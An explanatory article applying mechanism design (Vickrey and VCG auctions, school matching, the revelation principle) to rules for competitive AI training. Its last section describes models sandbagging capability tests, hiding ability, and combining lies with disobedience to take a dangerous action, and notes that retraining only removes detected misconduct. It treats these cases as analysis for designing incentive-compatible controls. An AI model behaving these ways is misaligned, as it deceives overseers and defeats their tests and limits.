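# Designing Environment Rules So That Competitive Training Produces the Intended Behavior

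## Auctions, matching systems and training environments as sets of rules

In competitive training, AI agents learn by playing against one another, usually in a simulated world called the training environment. The environment's builder writes its rules, which set what the agents can observe, which actions they can take and what earns them reward. Together, these rules determine which strategies are rewarded. Agents often find exploits, which are strategies that the rules allow and reward but the builder did not want. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, for example, the seekers learned to ride around on top of boxes.

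Economists have faced much the same problem with people for decades. They study it in a field called mechanism design, which they use to write rules for auctions, elections, contracts and the systems that place doctors in hospitals.

### Mechanisms and private information

Maskin (2007) explains in his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design*, that mechanism designers start from the outcome they want and ask whether any institution could produce it. Most economic theory instead starts from an existing institution and tries to predict its outcomes. A mechanism is a set of rules that determines what participants may do and the outcome and payoffs that follow from their combined actions. The designer is whoever writes those rules. In an auction, the outcome is who gets which item and who pays how much, and the designer is usually the seller. In a national election, the outcome is a winner, and the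 designers may be the people who wrote the constitution.

The system that gives American doctors their first hospital jobs is a mechanism too. Students rank the hospitals where they interviewed, hospitals rank the students, and an algorithm uses the lists to match them. According to Roth (2002), in *The Economist as Engineer*, hospitals used to compete for good students by making offers earlier and earlier. By the 1940s they were hiring students two years before graduation, with little evidence of how those students would turn out. Each hospital had a reason to make its offers slightly before its rivals did, but the resulting early hiring suited almost nobody. After the central match began in the early 1950s, hospitals filled more than 95% of positions through it for about two decades.

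Designing rules is difficult because the participants know things the designer needs to know, and they have their own reasons to distort what they reveal. If a government already knew the best outcome, it could simply order it. Maskin's small example shows both the problem and a way around it.

An energy authority must pick one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. Either both care mostly about the present or both care mostly about the future, and only they know which. The authority wants a fuel that both rank first or second, which is oil if they care mostly about the present and gas if they care mostly about the future. The obvious mechanism is to ask them, then pick oil if both say "present", pick gas if both say "future", and flip a coin if they disagree. But Alice prefers gas to oil in either case, so she always says "future", and Bob always prefers oil to gas, so he always says "present".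 The authority therefore flips a coin every time and picks the right fuel half the time.

Maskin's alternative drops the question altogether. Alice picks a row, Bob picks a column at the same moment, and the cell where they meet is the fuel:

| | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: top** | oil | coal |
| **Alice: bottom** | nuclear | gas |

In the present-minded case, Bob ranks nuclear first, then oil, coal and gas, so left is better for him whichever row Alice picks. Alice expects him to pick left, and she prefers oil to nuclear, so she picks top and they get oil. In the future-minded case, bottom is better for Alice whichever column Bob picks. Bob expects her to pick bottom, and he prefers gas to nuclear, so he picks right and they get gas. In both cases the authority gets the fuel it wanted, even though neither Alice nor Bob cares about its goal.

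A strategy is a participant's plan for what to do in every situation it might face. A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other, given what everyone else is doing. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per participant, in which no participant can gain by changing only its own. Top and left is an equilibrium in the first case, and bottom and right is one in the second.

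### Two bidders who each bid half

The standard worked example is an auction for a single item with two bidders. Each bidder knows its own value for the item but not the other's. The values are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. Both submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. A bidder that bids its full value earns nothing when it wins. Bidding less raises the profit from winning but lowers the chance of winning.

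Suppose the rival bids half its value. Its bid is then equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, so a bid of *b* in that range beats it with probability 2*b*. A bidder with value *v* who bids *b* can expect

2*b* × (*v* − *b*).

The slope of this expression is 2*v* − 4*b*, which is zero at the peak, *b* = *v*/2. For a value of 0.7, the best bid is 0.35. It wins 70% of the time, for an average profit of 0.245, while bids of 0.30 and 0.40 both bring in 0.24. Bidding half of one's value is therefore a best response to an opponent who does the same, so two bidders who both follow this rule are in equilibrium. Brown University's *Bayes-Nash Equilibrium in the First-Price Auction* (2025) contains the proof for *n* bidders, who each bid (*n* − 1)/*n* of their value. With ten bidders, each bids nine tenths of their value, so competition removes most of the profit.

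The two-bidder result also holds when the rival bids a fraction of its value other than one half. Kellogg's *DECS 452 Week 1 Supplement*, a handout for a business school course, lets the rival bid any fixed fraction *f*. The expected profit becomes (*v* − *b*) × *b*/*f*, and changing *f* raises or lowers the whole curve without moving its peak. (If *f* is below one half, there is no point in bidding above *f*, since a bid of *f* already beats every bid the rival can make.) The result does depend on there being two bidders, on neither minding risk, on values that are independent and uniform from zero upward, and on the payment rule. If the winner pays the loser's bid instead, bidding one's full value is best.

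In Kellogg's results from running the exercise between 1989 and 2016, with values from $0 to $100, people bid far more than the theory recommends. A bid of $35 would have beaten a rival 70% of the time if everyone had bid half their value, but it actually did so only 42% of the time. Even so, a bidder who followed the half rule against these bids would have earned about 98% of the most that anyone could have. The equilibrium predicted people's bids poorly, but following it was still a good strategy. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no participant gains by changing only their own, and participants may never reach it.

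Bidders can also do better by not competing. If two bidders value the item at 0.8 and 0.6, they bid 0.4 and 0.3 under the half rule, and the seller receives 0.4. If the weaker bidder agrees to bid nothing, the other gets the item for almost nothing, and they can swap roles in the next auction. This is collusion, in which participants restrain competition among themselves at others' expense, here the seller's. In a single auction the agreement is not an equilibrium, because the bidder who promised to stay out would gain by making a small bid. When the same two bidders meet repeatedly, the threat of returning to competitive bidding can sustain the agreement. Some economists use the word more strictly, only for restraint that participants maintain by punishing whoever breaks it.

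### Agents that learn from reward

The bidder in the half rule's derivation works out a strategy with algebra, whereas an AI agent in a training environment usually finds a good strategy, if it finds one, by trial and error. ACM (2025), the computing society that gives the Turing Award, describes an agent as an entity that perceives and acts, and reward as a signal about the quality of its behavior. Reinforcement learning is the process of using that signal to learn to behave more successfully. In a game such as chess, the signal can be as simple as a positive number for a win and a negative number for a loss.

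The agent learns a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each available action based on what the agent has observed so far. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The agent does not need to know the rules of its environment in advance, or what the reward is for. It learns only from the rewards its actions bring, so if the environment rewards something the designer never thought of, training reinforces that too.

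In self-play, an agent's opponents or partners are current or past copies of itself. Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned this way in the late 1950s. With self-play, the designer doesn't have to find opponents, and the opponents improve along with the learner.

Opponents that learn also change the task an agent faces. In the auction, a learning bidder with a value of 0.7 might face a rival that bids only 0.3 of its own value. The rival never bids above 0.3, so a bid of 0.3 always wins and earns 0.4. If the rival then learns to bid half its value, the same bid wins 60% of the time and earns 0.24 on average, although no rule has changed. The effect on strategy is mild here, since the learner's best bid only shifts from 0.30 to 0.35. It is larger in rock-paper-scissors, where an agent that learns to answer rock with paper gives its opponent a reason to learn scissors, and paper then becomes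 the worst move.

Developers commonly train each agent as though it were alone, treating the other agents as part of the environment. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows that this is exactly right while the other agents stay fixed but fails once they learn. An agent's stored experience then comes from games against policies that no longer exist, and the value it is trying to estimate keeps changing.

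### The two fields side by side

Game theory and reinforcement learning have different words for many of the same things. A strategy is a policy and a payoff is a reward. Garrido-Merchán extends the dictionary to the designer's side:

| Mechanism design | Training environment |
|---|---|
| Rule that turns everyone's actions into an outcome | Environment logic |
| Payments | Reward |
| Social goal | Intended behavior |
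| Bid, or other report about oneself | Whatever an agent communicates about itself, such as a stated ability |
| Incentive compatibility: honest and obedient behavior is an equilibrium | Exploits do not pay |

Choosing a reward so that an agent's best policy is the intended one is a mechanism design problem with one participant. The problem is harder with several agents because the designer has to aim at an equilibrium, and there may be many equilibria. Garrido-Merchán compares an agent that exploits a flawed reward to a contractor who makes the most of a badly written contract, a comparison that places the fault in the contract.

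Agents in AI systems can also have private information, as bidders in an auction do. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, look at systems in which one language model assigns subtasks to others. The supervising model does not see everything a subordinate has read, and often does not see the reasoning behind its answer. These systems therefore have both of the problems that economists call hidden information, such as what an agent knows or how able it is, and hidden action, such as how much effort it puts in once it has the job. The designer can use the same tools as in economics, a decision rule that limits which outcomes can happen and a transfer rule that attaches rewards and penalties to them.

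### Where the likeness is loose

Garrido-Merchán calls the match between reward design and mechanism design exact. That is true for an ideal learner, which always finds the best policy for its reward. Real training differs from a real auction in several ways, some of which help the trainer.

One difference is money. In the textbook model that Rauba and colleagues set out, payments to the participants may not add up to more than zero, so the designer cannot use outside funds to get the outcome it wants. A trainer's rewards are numbers in a program, and *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) points out that such rewards can be free and unbounded. Most economic mechanisms must also account for people staying away if they expect to lose by taking part. A trainer can ignore this constraint because agents in a simulation cannot opt out.

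Trainers can also test rules more freely than market designers can. In each of the markets that Roth discusses, the designers had about a year between receiving the commission and delivering the rules, and the doctors' match affects more than 20,000 careers each time it runs. A trainer can replay a game millions of times, change one rule, restore the agents to an earlier copy and run it again. Restoring the agents erases whatever they learned from the version that went wrong, whereas bidders remember a flawed auction.

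The last difference favors the auctioneer, who faces people with aims of their own and can usually guess the main one, which is to get the item at a low price. Training forms the agent's aims as well as its abilities, and Bergemann and colleagues start from the premise that the designer knows neither for certain. They offer more than one reading of an AI system's "preferences". The most literal is that they are whatever training has reinforced. Another is that the word is shorthand for the system making choices consistent enough to describe as if it were maximizing something.

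If the literal reading is even roughly right, reward is both the payoff within the game and an influence on what the agent will go on to pursue, so a trainer who changes a rule also changes the participants. Ordinary auctions lack this second effect, since charging a bidder less for a painting does not normally change how much the bidder likes it. A proof about incentives takes preferences as given, so it applies to a trained agent only if training produced the preferences assumed in the proof. An agent could earn full reward in training while acquiring an aim that merely coincided with the reward there.

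### Four views

People who work on these problems favor different remedies. One view is that the designer should choose rules that make the wanted behavior each participant's best choice, so that no one gains from an exploit. A second is that participants will find exploits in almost any rules, so the designer should watch play and repair the rules as exploits appear. A third is that there are too many possible rules for people to search by hand, so an algorithm should do it. A fourth is that the designer should shape the agents and their training partners as well as the rules. Someone may combine several of these views, for instance by starting with rules proven to prevent gains from exploits and still watching what the agents do.

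## First view: make the wanted behavior each participant's best choice

In the first-price auction described above, a bidder has to think about its rival before choosing a bid, and bidding half its value is right only under particular assumptions. People who hold the first view see this as a fault in the rules. They argue that good rules leave nothing to gain from strategy, so participants can simply report what they want. Roth (2009), in *What Have We Learned from Market Design?*, says that to work well, a marketplace must, among other things, let people take part in the simplest way without putting themselves at risk.

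Economists call rules strategy-proof if reporting the truth is a best choice whatever the others do. This is the strongest form of incentive compatibility, since under weaker forms honesty may be best only if the others are honest too. Participants in a strategy-proof auction don't have to guess how others will bid, because bidding truthfully is a best choice however many bidders there are and however their values are distributed.

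### Paying the second-highest bid

In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), Vickrey found such an auction by changing one rule. Bidders still submit sealed bids and the highest bidder still wins, but the winner pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose a bidder values the item at *v*, and the highest of the other bids is *p*. If it wins, it pays *p* and gains *v* − *p*. If it loses, it gains nothing. It therefore wants to win whenever *p* is below *v* and to lose whenever *p* is above *v*, and a bid of exactly *v* does both. No other bid can do better, because the bid affects only whether the bidder wins and has no effect on the price. For a bidder with a value of 0.7, three possible bids compare like this:

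| Highest rival bid | Profit from bidding 0.35 | Profit from bidding 0.7 | Profit from bidding 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

A bid below what the item is worth to the bidder sometimes misses a profitable purchase, and a bid above it sometimes wins at a loss. Vickrey also noted that bidders save effort, because each can focus on what the item is worth to them without researching the other bidders.

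Under Vickrey's rule the seller collects only the lower bid, but bidders bid more than they did before. With two values spread evenly from 0 to 1, the higher one averages 2/3 and the lower one 1/3. The seller receives half of the higher value under the half rule and the lower value under Vickrey's rule, and both average 1/3. Vickrey showed that the two averages agree for any number of such bidders.

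If the winner paid the third-highest bid, honest bidding would no longer always be the best choice. Suppose a bidder who values the item at 0.7 faces bids of 0.8 and 0.3. The bidder loses by bidding honestly, but wins and pays only 0.3 by bidding 0.9. Honest bidding is always best only when the price equals the lowest bid that would still have won.

Vickrey's proof assumes an honest auctioneer and no collusion. A seller could raise the price by submitting a fake bid just below the top one, so he suggested that a trustworthy third party collect the bids and deliver them together. Collusion is harder to deal with. An honest auction between bidders with values of 0.8 and 0.6 brings the seller 0.6, but if the weaker bidder agrees to bid nothing, the seller gets nothing. The rule that makes honest bidding safe also makes this agreement easy to keep, because the stronger bidder can still bid 0.8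 without paying more. Unlike in a single first-price auction, the weaker bidder can't gain by breaking the agreement, since it could win only by paying more than the item is worth to it.

### Charging each participant for its effect on the others

Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended the idea in the early 1970s to choices of almost any kind, and economists now speak of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. Participants report how much they value each possible outcome, and the mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total. Participant *i* then pays

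(the highest total value the others could have had without *i*) − (the total value the others get from the chosen outcome).

In a single-item auction this is the second-highest bid, since the runner-up would have had the item if the winner had stayed away.

Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, proves in a few lines that the rule is strategy-proof. Participant *i*'s profit is its own value for the chosen outcome, plus the others' value for that outcome, minus the best the others could have had without it. The first two terms add up to the total value for everyone. The last term does not depend on anything *i* reports. So *i* does best when the total is as high as possible, and the mechanism achieves that if *i* tells the truth. (Garrido-Merchán pairs the payment with the counterfactual baseline in reinforcement learning, which trainers use to credit each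 agent in a team with the difference its own action made.)

Take an auction of two items, A and B, in which the bidders have these values:

| | A alone | B alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bidder 1** | 10 | 4 | 12 |
| **Bidder 2** | 7 | 6 | 11 |

The best split gives A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2, for a total of 16. Without bidder 1, bidder 2 would have had both items, worth 11 to it. It now gets only B, worth 6, so bidder 1 pays the difference of 5. By the same reasoning, bidder 2 pays 12 − 10 = 2. Bidder 1 makes a profit of 10 − 5 = 5. If it falsely claimed that the pair was worth 20, it would win both items, pay 11 and make a profit of only 1.

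Despite these properties, *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* (Ausubel and Milgrom, 2006) found that hardly anyone used the general version, although Facebook has since sold advertising with it. One of the paper's examples shows why sellers are wary. A government sells two radio licenses. One firm wants only the pair and would pay $2 billion for it, while two other firms want one license each and would each pay $2 billion. The two firms that want single licenses win. If either one had stayed out, the other bidders could still have won licenses worth a total of $2 billion to them, the same as they get now. Each winner therefore pays nothing, and the government earns no revenue even though three firms competed for the licenses.

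The mechanism is also vulnerable to bidders acting together. If the two smaller firms each valued a license at only $0.5 billion, they should lose, but if both bid $2 billion, they win and again pay nothing. A single firm bidding under two names could do the same. Ausubel and Milgrom show that these problems cannot arise if the items are substitutes for every bidder, meaning roughly that no one needs one item in order to want another. If the items are not substitutes, the designer has few ways to fix the problems. Jerry Green, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Bengt Holmström proved in 1979 that, under weak assumptions, VCG is the only direct mechanism that makes honesty a best choice whatever others do, always picks the outcome with the highest total value and charges losing bidders nothing. A seller who wants more revenue has to give up one of these three properties.

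### Matching students to schools

Cities do not sell places in their public schools, so they need a way to reward honesty without payments. Gale and Shapley, in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (1962), introduced an algorithm called deferred acceptance that can do this. In the version for schools, each student ranks the schools, and each school has a fixed number of seats and a priority order, which might put the brothers and sisters of current pupils first. The algorithm then works as follows:

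1. Every student applies to the first school on her list. Each school provisionally accepts applicants in priority order until its seats are full and rejects the rest.
2. Every rejected student applies to the next school on her list. Each school compares the new applicants with the students it has provisionally accepted, keeps those with the highest priority and rejects the rest.
3. The second step repeats until no rejected student has a school left to try. The provisional places then become final.

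The process ends because no student applies to the same school twice. The result is stable, meaning that no student prefers another school that has an empty seat or has admitted someone with lower priority than her. If Ana prefers Elm to the school she gets, she must have applied to Elm earlier and lost to students with higher priority. Later rounds could only replace those students with others of still higher priority.

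From 1999, Boston used the same kind of lists and priorities, except that acceptances were final. Schools first filled their seats with students who had ranked them first, then gave any remaining seats to students who had ranked them second, and so on.

Suppose three schools have one seat each, and three students have these true preferences:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
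| **Ana** | Elm | Oak | Pine |
| **Ben** | Elm | Oak | Pine |
| **Cara** | Oak | Elm | Pine |

At Elm, Ben has the highest priority, followed by Ana and then Cara. At Oak the order is Ana, Cara, Ben. Pine takes whoever is left.

If everyone is honest under the Boston rule, Ben gets Elm and Cara gets Oak in the first round. Ana has the highest priority at Oak, but it is her second choice, and Cara's seat is already final by the second round. Ana ends up at Pine. She would have got Oak if she had falsely listed it as her first choice.

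Under deferred acceptance, the first round is the same, except that Cara's place at Oak is provisional. After Elm rejects Ana, she applies to Oak and takes Cara's seat because she has higher priority. Cara then applies to Elm, loses to Ben and goes to Pine. Ana gets Oak with an honest list, and applying to Elm first does not hurt her chances at Oak.

Lester Dubins, David Freedman and Alvin Roth proved in the 1980s that deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for students when the students do the applying and can list as many schools as they like.

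The example also shows how the Boston rule could look better than it was. When students rank schools honestly, it gives two of the three their first choice, while deferred acceptance gives only one. If Ana learns to put Oak first, the official count of first choices under the Boston rule is still two out of three, although Oak was not the school she wanted most.

### Strategic ranking in Boston

Four economists, including Roth, met Boston's school officials in October 2003, after the *Boston Globe* reported on weaknesses in the city's school choice rule. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006) recall in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* that the officials at first doubted that parents would misstate their preferences. The economists asked which elementary school was the most popular, and the officials named the Lyndon. When the economists asked whether every family nearby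 ranked it first, the officials said of course not, because you could not get into it without priority.

In its guide, the city told parents who wanted a better chance of getting their first choice to "consider choosing less popular schools". Some parents had organized to work out more detailed advice. In its October 2003 minutes, the West Zone Parent Group recommended either putting an undersubscribed school first, or putting a popular one first and a less popular, "safe" one second. In January 2005, a parent wrote to the group's email list that the family really liked the Philbrick but did not live close enough to have priority there. They planned to put the Manning first, where they did have priority, and worried that the Philbrick had become too popular to be worth listing second.

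Officials wanted evidence from the city's records, which contain the lists that families submitted but not their true preferences. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues therefore looked for a choice that was a mistake whatever a family wanted. They called a school overdemanded if more students ranked it first than it had seats. Under the Boston rule, such a school was always full before second choices were considered, so listing it second was useless and could make the student miss a lower choice that filled up in the meantime.

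Many families evidently knew this. In 2001–02, 151 students ranked the Lyndon first, for 50 seats, but only 45 ranked it second. The Quincy, another popular school, had 187 first choices and 35 second choices. The Timilty, a middle school that took students from the whole city and had no neighborhood parents' group behind it, had no such drop. It had 263 seats and 618 students ranked it first, so none of the 536 who ranked it second had any chance of getting in that way.

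Of the 15,135 students in that year's data, 2,910 ranked overdemanded schools both first and second. About 27% of them (782 students) got no school on their list, compared with 6% or 7% of all students. Much of that gap is probably due to their taste for popular schools, which were hard to get into however one ranked them. To isolate the effect of the mistake, the economists reran the assignment with the wasted second choice deleted. Only 63 of the 782 would then have got a school on their list. This is a lower bound on the harm, since it covers only one kind of mistake and the smallest possible correction, and it leaves out families who gave up a favorite school to play safe. No one can tell from the records how many families did that.

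The city was persuaded because some parents knew how to strategize and others did not. In a memo of May 2005, Superintendent Thomas Payzant wrote that a strategy-proof rule "levels the playing field" by reducing the harm to parents who do not strategize or do it badly. At a public hearing in June, a father who had been through the process 12 times said he had to tell other parents, "don't make your first choice your first choice". The School Committee voted in July 2005 to adopt deferred acceptance.

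Before the vote, the economists had also checked what would happen if families kept submitting the same lists out of habit. The share of elementary students who got their stated first choice would have fallen only from 77.9% to 73.7%, so the change carried little risk even if parents were slow to trust it.

A task force had preferred another strategy-proof rule, top trading cycles, which lets students exchange priorities. Deferred acceptance can leave two students each at the school the other would prefer, because swapping them would pass over a third student with higher priority for one of the seats. Top trading cycles allows the swap. Payzant argued that some priorities, such as the one for siblings, belong to a particular child at a particular school and should not be exchanged.

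### The revelation principle

In Vickrey's auction and deferred acceptance, participants report their private information directly. Other mechanisms are indirect, such as the energy example, where Alice and Bob picked a row and a column, and the many auctions that run over several rounds. One might hope that an elaborate game could achieve something that direct reporting cannot.

The revelation principle rules this out. If a mechanism produces certain outcomes in equilibrium, there is another in which participants only report their private information, honesty is an equilibrium, and the outcomes and payments are the same. Nisan proves this by constructing a new mechanism that takes each participant's report, computes what that participant would have done in the original equilibrium, and does it on their behalf. If a participant could gain by lying to the new mechanism, they could also have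 gained in the old one by acting as though their information were different, which is impossible in an equilibrium.

The first-price auction with two bidders becomes a mechanism in which each bidder states its value, the designer bids half that amount for it, and the winner pays the bid. If a bidder with a value of 0.7 claims 0.6, the designer bids 0.30 for it instead of its best bid, 0.35. The energy authority can also return to asking Alice and Bob for their preferences. This failed earlier because the authority flipped a coin when they disagreed. Suppose it instead picks nuclear when Alice says "future" and Bob says "present", and coal when Alice says "present" and Bob says "future". The table is then the original one with new row and column labels, and honest answers are an equilibrium.

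Participants have no stronger reason to be honest in the new mechanism than they had to play their equilibrium strategies in the original game. In the converted first-price auction, telling the truth is best if the rival also tells the truth, but may not be if the rival lies. The new mechanism is strategy-proof only if each participant in the original game had a best choice that did not depend on what the others did.

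The principle also doesn't guarantee that participants will end up in the honest equilibrium, since there may be others. Even Vickrey's auction has bad equilibria. If two bidders' values never exceed 1, one can always bid 1 and the other always 0. The seller then receives nothing, but neither bidder gains by changing its bid, because the first already wins for free and the second could win only by paying 1.

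The new mechanism may also be impractical. For example, participants might have to report a value for every combination of dozens of items. Nisan notes that a mechanism with several rounds can spare them much of this communication and calculation. Participants must trust the designer, too, to use their answers only as announced. Vickrey suggested using a third party for the bids because he had the same worry.

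The principle is most useful for proving that something cannot be done. If no direct, honest mechanism achieves some goal, then no mechanism of any kind achieves it in equilibrium.

### What a designer has to give up

Voting is the hardest case. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that the only strategy-proof voting rule without payments or chance is dictatorship, in which one particular voter's favorite always wins. This holds when at least three outcomes are possible and voters may rank them in any order. Under any other rule without payments or chance, some voter will then sometimes do better by misreporting, as when a hopeless candidate's supporter votes for the less bad of the two leaders.

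A designer who wants neither a dictator nor strategic voting has to relax one of the conditions. With only two options, majority vote is strategy-proof. Restricting the preferences participants can have also works. If three people sharing an office want temperatures of 18, 20 and 23 degrees, and each likes a setting less the further it is from their ideal, the designer can choose the middle request. The person who wants 23 gains nothing by asking for 30. Deferred acceptance also relies on a restriction, that each student cares only about her own place, while Vickrey's auction and VCG rely on money.

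In Boston only the families could act strategically, because the city set the priorities. Hospitals rank doctors themselves, and Roth proved in 1982 that no stable matching rule is strategy-proof for both sides of such a market. A market with two doctors and two hospitals is enough to show why. Doctor 1 prefers hospital A and doctor 2 prefers hospital B, while A prefers doctor 2 and B prefers doctor 1. One stable matching gives both doctors their first choice, and the other gives both hospitals theirs.

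If the rule picks the stable matching that the doctors prefer, hospital A can falsely claim that it would rather leave its post empty than hire doctor 1. The only stable matching is then the one the hospitals prefer, so A gets doctor 2. If the rule favors the hospitals, doctor 1 can likewise gain by falsely claiming that only hospital A is acceptable.

The designer must therefore choose which side to protect, or give up stability. The American match has protected the doctors since 1998, when it switched to a version of deferred acceptance in which doctors propose, although the guarantee does not strictly cover couples who apply together. In *An Invitation to Market Design*, Kominers, Teytelboym and Crawford (2017) give a good reason for protecting doctors, which is that they go through the match once and cannot learn from experience, while hospitals return every year. They also note evidence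 that some applicants misreport even when honesty is best.

Leaving the hospitals unprotected seems to do little harm in practice. Roth (2008) says in *What have we learned from market design?*, an earlier version of the 2009 essay, that a hospital in a market this large is very unlikely to gain by misreporting. New York's high schools, some of which choose their own students, offer similar evidence. Under the city's old system, many schools hid places from the central office to fill later with students who were unhappy with their assignments. By Roth's account, schools learned within three years of the 2003 switch to a stable match that hiding places no longer benefited them.

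Giving up stability has worked out worse. Several British regions used rules like Boston's to match medical graduates with employers. Each abandoned its rule after participants gamed it, according to Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues in *The Boston Public School Match* (2005). In Newcastle and Birmingham, students and employers commonly agreed beforehand and then listed only each other. The regions also differed in other ways, but when John Kagel and Roth compared Newcastle's rule with Edinburgh's stable one in a laboratory, with everything else held equal, the difference in rules was enough to reproduce Newcastle's failure.

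Money does not remove every limit either. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied trade between a seller and a buyer who each privately know how much they value an item. They assumed that the two values are independent and that their possible ranges overlap, so nobody knows in advance whether a trade is worthwhile. They proved that no mechanism then has an equilibrium in which trade takes place exactly when the buyer values the item more, both sides are willing to take part, and no outsider has to add money.

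Under VCG, if the seller values the item at 0.3 and the buyer at 0.8, the buyer pays 0.3 and the seller receives 0.8. Each price depends only on the other side's report, so neither can improve its price by lying, but someone else has to supply the missing 0.5. Vickrey found the same shortfall in 1961 when he considered a public agency that would buy and sell a commodity on such terms, and he doubted that the gain could ever justify the cost.

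A designer without a subsidy has to accept that some worthwhile trades will not happen. The simplest solution is a fixed price. If both values are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1 and the price is 0.5, each side only says yes or no, and answering honestly is always its best choice. However, a buyer who values the item at 0.45 and a seller who values it at 0.2 miss a trade that would have helped both. On average, the fixed price still captures three quarters of the possible gains from trade. Designers who can create rewards without having to fund them, as the trainer of an AI system often can, may provide the subsidy instead. A designer can also make participation compulsory, but some buyers and sellers will then lose by taking part.

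## Incentive-compatible rules for AI agents

In an auction, the seller collects the bids and then hands over the item. The builder of an AI agent instead relies on the agent to carry out the work, so the rules must cover what the agent does as well as what it reports. Bergemann and colleagues extended mechanism design to this case in September 2026.

### Agents that can hide what they are able to do

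In this model, an agent's type consists of its preferences, the actions it can take and what it can find out about the world. The agent knows its type, but the designer doesn't. The agent makes a report, receives a recommendation, learns something about the situation and then acts. Its payoff is the value it places on the result plus a reward, which the designer has fixed in advance for each combination of report and action. A reward of minus infinity means the action is forbidden.

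A "report" can be any behavior that the designer takes into account beforehand, such as a test score, an interview answer or a record from a trial period. A model that sandbags, meaning that it deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous skills, is therefore misreporting its type. A model can do this without understanding its situation. If developers retrain models whenever they catch misconduct, only the misconduct they miss will remain.

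An agent can deliberately score below its ability on a test but not above it, so a good score proves at least that much ability. A weak chess program, for example, can't win on purpose the way a strong one can lose on purpose.

Whether such tests help the designer depends on how ability and preferences are related. Suppose the right action is a number *θ*, equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The model observes *θ* but prefers the action *θ* + *b*, where *b* is its bias. The designer cannot check *θ*, but it can cap the action, as a spending limit does, and wants to keep the average squared error low. With a cap of *k*, the model hits the cap whenever *θ* lies between *k* − *b* and 1. The best cap equals the midpoint of that range, (1 + *k* − *b*)/2, which gives *k* = 1 − *b* for biases up to one half. A model with a bias of 0.1 should get a cap of 0.9, and one with a bias of 0.4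 should get a cap of 0.6.

Now suppose there is a weaker model, which cannot take any action above 0.8, and a stronger one, which can go up to 1. The designer knows the bias that goes with each level of ability, but not which model it is facing. The ideal caps are:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| **Stronger model less biased (0.4 and 0.1)** | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| **Stronger model more biased (0.1 and 0.4)** | 0.8 | 0.6 |

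In the first row, the stronger model has no reason to hide its ability, because it would get a tighter cap. The weaker model would benefit from the looser cap but cannot pass the test for it. The designer does as well as if it knew which model it had. In the second row, the stronger model would fail the test on purpose to get the cap of 0.8. To prevent this, the designer has to give the stronger model a cap at least as loose as the weaker one's. The best option is then to set the same cap for both, which makes the test useless. Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of abilities, with bias falling or rising steadily as ability grows.

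### Honesty and obedience together

Bergemann and colleagues prove that the revelation principle also holds for agents that act. In the new, direct mechanism, agents report their types and receive plans they can carry out, and they do best by reporting honestly and then following the plan. The proof resembles the one for auctions, but it must also show that an agent that pretends to be weaker in the new mechanism could have done the same in the old one, by sending the messages a weaker agent would have sent. This step assumes that agents can always hide ability.

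The designer now has to rule out more than lies. An agent might also report honestly and then disobey, or lie and then disobey. Suppose a strong agent values a safe action at 1 and a dangerous one at 3, and a weak agent can take only the safe one. After a report of "strong", the designer adds 1 for the safe action and deducts 5 for the dangerous one. After a report of "weak", it adds and deducts nothing, since a weak agent could not take the dangerous action anyway. The strong agent's total payoffs are:

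| | Safe action | Dangerous action |
|---|---|---|
| **Reports "strong"** | 2 | −2 |
| **Reports "weak"** | 1 | 3 |

An agent that only lies lowers its payoff from 2 to 1, and one that only disobeys lowers it to −2, but an agent that does both raises it to 3. A designer who checked for each kind of cheating separately would miss this. Penalizing the dangerous action after either report solves the problem, even though an agent that honestly reports "weak" could never take that action.

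### Scoring each agent's report against the other's

A designer who cannot check a report against the facts may be able to check it against another agent's report. In an example from Bergemann and colleagues, the state of the world is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If it is 1, two agents both see the signal H. If it is 0, one of them, chosen at random, sees L and the other sees H. The designer wants both agents to take action 1 in state 1 and action 0 in state 0, but the agents prefer action 1 in either state, so an agent that sees L has a motive to report H.

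The signals are related, so each one tells an agent something about what the other saw. An agent that sees H thinks the other saw H with probability 2/3, while an agent that sees L is certain that the other saw H. The designer treats each report as a forecast of the other agent's report, and scores it by the formula

2 × (probability the forecast gave to the other's actual report) − (sum of the forecast's squared probabilities).

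Reporting H counts as a forecast of 2/3 for H and 1/3 for L, and reporting L as a forecast that the other will certainly report H. The scores are then:

| | Other reports H | Other reports L |
|---|---|---|
| **Reports H** | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| **Reports L** | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the other agent reports its signal honestly. An agent that saw H expects a score of 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 from reporting H, and 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 from reporting L. An agent that saw L expects 1 from reporting L and 7/9 from reporting H. Telling the truth raises the expected score by 2/9 in both cases.

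The designer then asks for action 1 if both agents report H and for action 0 otherwise, and forbids anything else. It also deducts the value the agents place on action 1, so that they no longer care which action it asks for. Only the score now influences their reports, and the designer gets the right actions every time.

The method works for any finite number of types if each type has different beliefs about the other agents. Lying lowers an agent's expected score by the squared distance between the beliefs of its true type and those of the type it claims to be, here (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 2/9. When types also differ in their preferences, an agent that lies may receive the wrong deduction and gain from it. The designer then multiplies all the scores by a number large enough to offset the gain. If an agent could gain as much as 1 by lying, multiplying by 4.5 would be enough.

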